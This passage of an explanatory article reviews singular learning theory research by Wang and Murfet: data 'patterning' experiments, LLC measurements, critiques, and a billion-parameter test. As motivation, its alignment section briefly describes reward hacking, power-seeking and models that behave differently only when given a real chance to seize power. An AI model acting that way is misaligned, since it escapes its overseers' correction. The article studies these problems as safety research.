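4. They generated thousands of new sequences of each type and substituted them for other incorrect sequences in the training data. This gave two modified datasets.
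5. They trained 100 new models on each of the three datasets.

| Training data | Intended change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Raise it for Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Raise it for Equal-Count | Fell for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

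The first intervention worked as planned, and all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The second moved the results towards Nested, but it did so by making Nested simpler, when it was meant to make Equal-Count more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for the linear approximation to hold. The second intervention also had a weaker effect, which they attribute to "almost equal" sequences already being fairly common in the original data.

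The training procedure was the same for every dataset and the shifts are large, which is good evidence that the added data caused the models to learn different rules. Both rules reject all of the added sequences, so none of these sequences directly shows which rule is right.

The experiment doesn't show that the LLC was the cause. The new data changed both the LLCs and the outcome, and it could have changed each separately. Counting easily rules out an "almost nested" sequence, but checking the nesting reveals no error until the last two brackets, so thousands of these sequences might make counting the easier rule to learn. The gap between the two LLCs moved in the direction that matches the outcome in both cases, which supports the LLC explanation, but two datasets are few. A stronger test would use many datasets, including some where the LLC and the ease of learning predict different results.

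Taken literally, the formula also fits the original runs poorly. At equal loss, a difference of 1 in LLC gives odds of n to 1, where n is the number of training examples, here 200,000. Nearly every run should therefore learn the same rule unless the two LLCs are almost identical, yet the runs were split. *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 survey of open problems, calls it "a central open question" whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

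### What it costs

Wang and Murfet measure compute in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on one piece of text. Training the small language model takes about 15 million forward passes, and measuring enough susceptibilities to draw one serpent takes about 40 million. The induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, about 500 times as many as training.

Wang and Murfet expect the ratio to improve as models grow. The compute needed for the most efficient training run grows with the square of the model's size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed set of tokens and components grows only in proportion to it. But the induction experiment needed so much compute because it measured every token in its training set. If that set grows along with the model, the compute needed to measure it also grows with the square of the model's size, and the ratio stays near 500. They suggest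 training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or intervening only during short critical periods, but haven't tested either idea.

### The case for alignment

In an appendix, Wang and Murfet describe how patterning might help with alignment, and they call these uses "prospective". Three of their examples rest on the idea that training can select an unwanted solution because it is simpler.

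- **Goal misgeneralisation.** A model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. If developers reward an agent for reaching cheese that is usually in a corner, it may learn to go to the corner.
- **Reward hacking.** A model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted. Reward models, which score other models' answers during training, may learn to favour long answers because length is simpler to represent than quality.
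- **Power-seeking.** Gaining resources or control helps with so many tasks that a general habit of doing so may be simpler than a separate solution for each.

The proposed remedy, as in the bracket experiment, is to find the training examples that make the unwanted solution relatively more complex and give them more weight. This depends first on the unwanted solution being simpler. Related theoretical work shows that a Bayesian learner can favor a simple policy that earns less reward over a complex one that earns more, but Wang and Murfet give no LLC measurements for any of the three examples.

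The remedy also requires someone to recognise the unwanted solution. In the bracket experiment, the researchers had finished models of both kinds and a test that distinguished them. A developer with such a test could often add its cases to the training data, for instance by putting the cheese in other places. Patterning would be more valuable where developers can't do this, perhaps because the models would behave differently only when given a real opportunity to seize power. But it is also hardest there to find out which models have the unwanted solution.

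Wang and Murfet also propose constraining unwanted structure directly, for example with the rule that "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". The target dμ would then be whatever change removes the response. A program can check whether a text contains an induction pattern, but nobody has a comparable definition of deception. Responding to deception is also different from deceiving. A model with no response to it might be unable to recognise a fraud or follow a crime novel, and it could still become deceptive through some structure that the chosen measurements miss.

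The paper acknowledges that specifying the right structures is "nontrivial" and suggests studying known cases of misalignment and compiling their susceptibility patterns. This could help against failures that resemble earlier ones, but it gives less protection against new kinds.

Wang and Murfet's best argument for patterning over ordinary data filtering is that a harmful pattern may be spread thinly over many examples. Deleting the obvious ones might leave the pattern in place or damage something else, and susceptibilities could show which data carries it. It is unclear whether patterning is precise enough for this, given the side effects in the induction experiment. They also say that the link between the properties they measure and safe behaviour needs further study.

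Their experiments used small models and simple tasks. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, using its losses on a benchmark as the target. They therefore did not need to specify an internal structure, but they were steering measured behaviour rather than a known circuit.

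## The dispute over practical value, 2023 to 2026

Most critics address singular learning theory or the Timaeus programme without naming George Wang. Their objections also apply to his papers, which use the same theory and estimator.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

Unlike the ideal learner of the free energy formula, gradient descent finds only solutions it can reach by small improvements. The LessWrong user kh, in *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, considers this a major problem. A landscape might have two craters that look the same near the bottom, one isolated and the other with a long valley sloping down into it. Their LLCs would be equal, but training would end in the second crater far more often because many more starting points lead to it.

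The valley stands for a structure that can form in steps that each lower the loss. Suppose a structure needs six correct weights, and each random try has a one in ten chance of getting a given weight right. Finding the structure takes about 60 tries if each correct weight lowers the loss by itself, but about a million if the loss doesn't improve until all six are right together. kh expects this gap to grow exponentially with the size of the structure.

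Simon Pepin Lehalleur, the first author of *You Are What You Eat*, replied that this is broadly compatible with developmental interpretability. In his view, the geometry of the landscape controls how structures develop, and nobody claims that gradient descent on realistic networks is the same as Watanabe's learning process. He is more optimistic than kh about finding the geometric quantities that matter, and he expects the LLC to be the most important of several. His position is more cautious than the 2023 conjecture by Hoogland and colleagues that most so-called phase transitions in training are transitions in Watanabe's sense.

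Skalse (2023), another critic of the theory, rejects this objection. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he cited earlier research and wrote that gradient descent is "empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling". A commenter disagreed, pointing out that networks capable of learning a general rule for modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder) sometimes memorise the examples instead. Skalse answered that a Bayesian learner would also sometimes memorise them. The disagreement depends on whether networks memorise more often than the theory predicts, but neither of them gave figures.

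Another complication is that developers usually stop training before it has settled, as *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) discusses. Many different functions may then have the same loss only because training hasn't yet separated them, so some of the degeneracy in a real network could come from unfinished training.

The objection matters little for the LLC as a measurement, because researchers estimate it around the weights a network has reached, whatever path led there. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* calls the posterior around such a point the network's "local Bayesian model". The objection is more serious for predictions about which solution training will reach, and the alignment case for patterning depends on such predictions. Wang and Murfet themselves call the correspondence between Bayesian learning and gradient descent a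 hypothesis, and no later result has settled it.

### The limit of unlimited data

Watanabe's theorems describe what happens as the number of training examples grows without limit. Skalse objected that this case was never mysterious, because older statistical theory explains why a well-behaved learner generalises when it has enough data. The puzzle is why neural networks generalise from so few examples relative to their number of weights.

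SLT's apparent answer is that the posterior favours solutions with a low LLC and that such solutions are simple. Skalse denied that a low LLC implies simplicity. His example was a model with 15 weights that can represent polynomials up to the fourth power. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of *x* is a product of two, and so on up to five weights for *x*⁴. He argued that the extra freedom would give an intricate solution such as *x*⁴ a lower LLC than a simpler one. Murfet wasn't sure that this example worked, and the solutions do have equal LLCs under the volume definition. But he accepted that a model can be built so that the intuitively simpler function has the higher LLC.

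Murfet then separated two questions. He thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with more weights than it seems to need can generalise at all, but he agreed that it had no deep answer to why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse replied that this second point was exactly his criticism. The criticism also affects Wang and Murfet's later argument that training may select an unwanted goal because that goal is simpler. A goal that is simple to describe in words need not have a low LLC, so someone would have to measure the LLC.

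Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, develops the objection to the unlimited-data limit much further. He has used LLC estimates in his own research and admires the work at Timaeus. His argument runs as follows:

1. For any fixed network, Watanabe's formula becomes exact once there is enough data. Vaintrob accepts this.
2. "Enough" may be far more data than anyone will ever have. The theory keeps the number of weights fixed while the data grows, but real networks have millions or billions of weights. In the worst case, the amount of data required grows exponentially with some power of that number.
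3. Exact degeneracy is fragile. Almost any small imperfection in how the network fits the task turns a degenerate valley into an ordinary bowl at the very bottom.
4. In the true limit, then, a realistic network should look almost like a model with no degeneracy, apart from small corrections for symmetries built into its design. The degeneracy that researchers observe is approximate, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

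A one-weight model illustrates the third step. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.01w². With 100 examples, the relevant part of the valley is wide enough for the w⁴ term to dominate, and the LLC appears to be about 1/4. With 100 million examples, only the narrow bottom matters, and the w² term dominates there. The LLC is then 1/2, its true value by the strict definition.

Vaintrob concedes that worst cases may not arise in practice, so he looks at two examples. In the first, networks learn modular addition. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, predicts that each neuron's weights will look like a random draw from one fixed distribution, and experiments confirm this. The free energy is then roughly a fixed amount per neuron. This amount comes from an integral and isn't a fraction, whereas the coefficient in SLT is always a fraction.

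In the second, a network has to reproduce a matrix as the product of two others. The result depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. SLT works if some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In matrices taken from real networks, the values shrink gradually, so there is no natural point below which to treat them as zero. If the *i*-th value is proportional to *i*<sup>−0.4</sup>, which is within the range Vaintrob gives, the 10th is 40% of the first, the 100th 16% and the 1,000th 6%. Vaintrob reports that in such cases the SLT formula gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, though he leaves out most of the mathematics.

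He concludes that the LLC estimate and susceptibilities are useful quantities from statistical physics, and that they would be just as useful if SLT's account of them were wrong.

Murfet had already answered part of this in the discussion with Skalse. He said SLT is not yet a theory of deep learning, and that only experiments can show whether the limit is a good guide. The free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with little data in a toy model, but he didn't know whether it would do so for large language models. A commenter on another of Vaintrob's posts, *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, pointed to a paper by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet on an "effective loss function". If the estimator responds to a simplified version of the landscape, approximate degeneracy might be the right thing to measure.

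Vaintrob's argument leaves the experimental findings intact but removes much of the guarantee behind them. Researchers can compare LLC estimates without the limit, but they need it to calculate the odds between two solutions. The argument might also explain why the bracket models split between two rules when the formula implied nearly all should learn the same one.

### Whether detecting stages makes AI safer

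*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, July 2024) explained the theory to newcomers as a conversation between two characters. One reader commented that he couldn't think of any use for the theory that was both plausible and considerably valuable. He argued that researchers can simply test a small transformer at intervals during training to find out when it acquires an ability. He also expected the behaviours that matter for safety to be spread over much of the network and to form through a huge number of tiny changes, so that monitoring for stages would reveal little about them.

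A mathematician working with Timaeus replied that alignment is largely a problem of generalisation, as *You Are What You Eat* would also argue. The early experiments used cases with known answers to validate the instrument. He pointed to the refined LLC, the subject of the 2024 paper led by Wang, as the answer to the worry about too many overlapping transitions. He said he had predicted in 2023 that the LLC would fall during some stages while the loss changed little, as later happened in the regression model. Ordinary performance tests could easily miss such a change. He conceded that the practical benefits had yet to arrive.

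The reader agreed that the theory had made some correct predictions, but said this didn't make it useful. He would change his mind considerably if the theory helped people better predict how models behave, even in a limited set of cases.

Later work partly meets this standard. Wang and Murfet changed which rule a model learned in their bracket experiment, although one of their two interventions didn't work as they intended. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Rohan Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million weights on grids in which the filled cells form a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn about these paths more easily from sparsely filled grids. When the team retrained it on different mixtures of grids, it learned faster when sparse ones were more common. These are real predictions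 about training data, but neither experiment involved a dangerous behaviour or one that a model might hide.

kh also doubts the connection to safety and writes that learning theory is "unfortunately hard to make relevant to ai alignment". This is less damning than it sounds, because kh thinks the same of nearly all existing alignment research, including interpretability.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, reviewed the 2023 agenda of Hoogland and colleagues much more favourably. She called it "one of the most interesting extant AI alignment research agendas", because few others try to understand deep learning directly with a mathematical tool that seems suited to the job. Her main reservation was that it centred on phase transitions rather than generalisation.

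She also identified two things missing from SLT. The first is an account of how ideal Bayesian inference, which requires too much computation to carry out, relates to the methods that actually train networks. The second is an account of what makes neural networks different from other degenerate models, essentially the question Murfet had left open in his exchange with Skalse. She wrote that with both, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning.

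Kosoy therefore praises the theory for what it might become, which leaves unanswered the reader's complaint about what stage detection can do now. Wang and his co-authors have since moved in the direction she preferred, most clearly with patterning. The case for detecting stages as a safety measure in its own right remains weak, because nobody has yet used an LLC curve to catch a harmful tendency that ordinary testing would have missed.

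### Results from small models

The language model in the first studies of stages had about 3 million weights, far fewer than any system people worry about. Researchers have since applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion, according to Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. (This is Wei Wang of the University of California, Los Angeles, not George Wang.) The estimator can therefore produce numbers for large models, but interpreting them is harder.

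Ji and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on Pythia-1B, a public language model with a billion weights. The task was to read nested brackets of several types and predict the right closing bracket. They first used standard interpretability methods to find the circuit responsible, without looking at the geometry. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs that encode the brackets, track which are still open and choose the one to close. When they removed the information about open brackets from the relevant components, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random information of the same size hardly affected it.

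They then examined the landscape around each component at 154 points in training. If the LLC reflects what a component does, it should be high for components that matter a lot to the task, and it should change when their importance changes. They measured a component's importance by how much switching it off changed the model's predictions.

The standard sampling method failed. With the usual settings, its noisy walk moved each weight by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained network. A pull back toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this hid the loss landscape completely. The team instead stayed within a region where the predictions remain nearly the same, and measured the total curvature around each component and an LLC-style count of the directions in which the loss rises steeply.

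| What the team compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| LLC estimate and importance, at the end of training | 0.64 |
| The same, for brackets in natural text | 0.16 |
| Changes in curvature and changes in the same component's importance | 0.51 |
| Changes in curvature and the typical change in importance across the model | 0.50 |
| Changes in the count and in importance, for components outside the circuit | 0.47 |
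| The same, for components in the circuit | 0.09 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The first result is encouraging, but it largely disappears on natural text, where the team hadn't identified the circuit. The changes in curvature mostly follow a trend shared by the whole model, so they are little help in identifying which component is developing. The count is more specific to each component, but it doesn't reflect the growth of the components that carry out the task. Ji and colleagues explain that these components become stronger along directions that are already steep, so the number of steep directions doesn't change.

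The team also found that the landscape inside the region they studied was almost a perfect bowl. Corrections for its more complicated shape typically changed the estimate by about 0.03% at one representative setting, so in this case the LLC gave almost no information beyond the curvature, unlike in the small regression model of 2024. According to the theory, the count should level off as the measurement becomes more sensitive, but it did not. Over one range, making the measurement 100 times more sensitive, which is like giving a Bayesian learner 100 times as much data, multiplied the count by about 16. The team found no gap between steep and flat directions that would make it level off, which is much like the problem Vaintrob described for matrices.

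One result favours the standard method. Although it strays far from the trained network, its estimates tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance back to the last unclosed bracket, and none of the local measurements did. Straying further may pick up something real, but not a property of the network's immediate surroundings.

The experiment covers one model and one artificial task, which the model performs only moderately well. It also examines single components, so it doesn't test whether plateaus in the LLC of a whole network mark developmental stages. But it changes the objection about size, because researchers can now run these methods on models with billions of weights. The first independent check at that scale gave mixed results.

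### Resolution's bets

Resolution, the nonprofit Wang now lists as his affiliation, started in June 2026. Its founding team includes Murfet, Hoogland and Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Resolution planned to grow to between 40 and 80 staff within two years and to use AI agents for much of its research. It later received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, according to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures 160m grant to accelerate AI alignment research*.

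Resolution wants stronger reasons to expect a superintelligent AI to be safe before anyone trains one. Its founders describe their research directions, which include SLT, as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". They also acknowledge that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train the largest models.

The founders expect SLT to need help from other fields even if it succeeds. It might show when and how to intervene in training, but it can't determine which behaviour developers should aim for. They look to scalable oversight for that, a field that studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In one method, two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. The founders think SLT could help in return by showing which habits a model is likely to learn under this kind of supervision.
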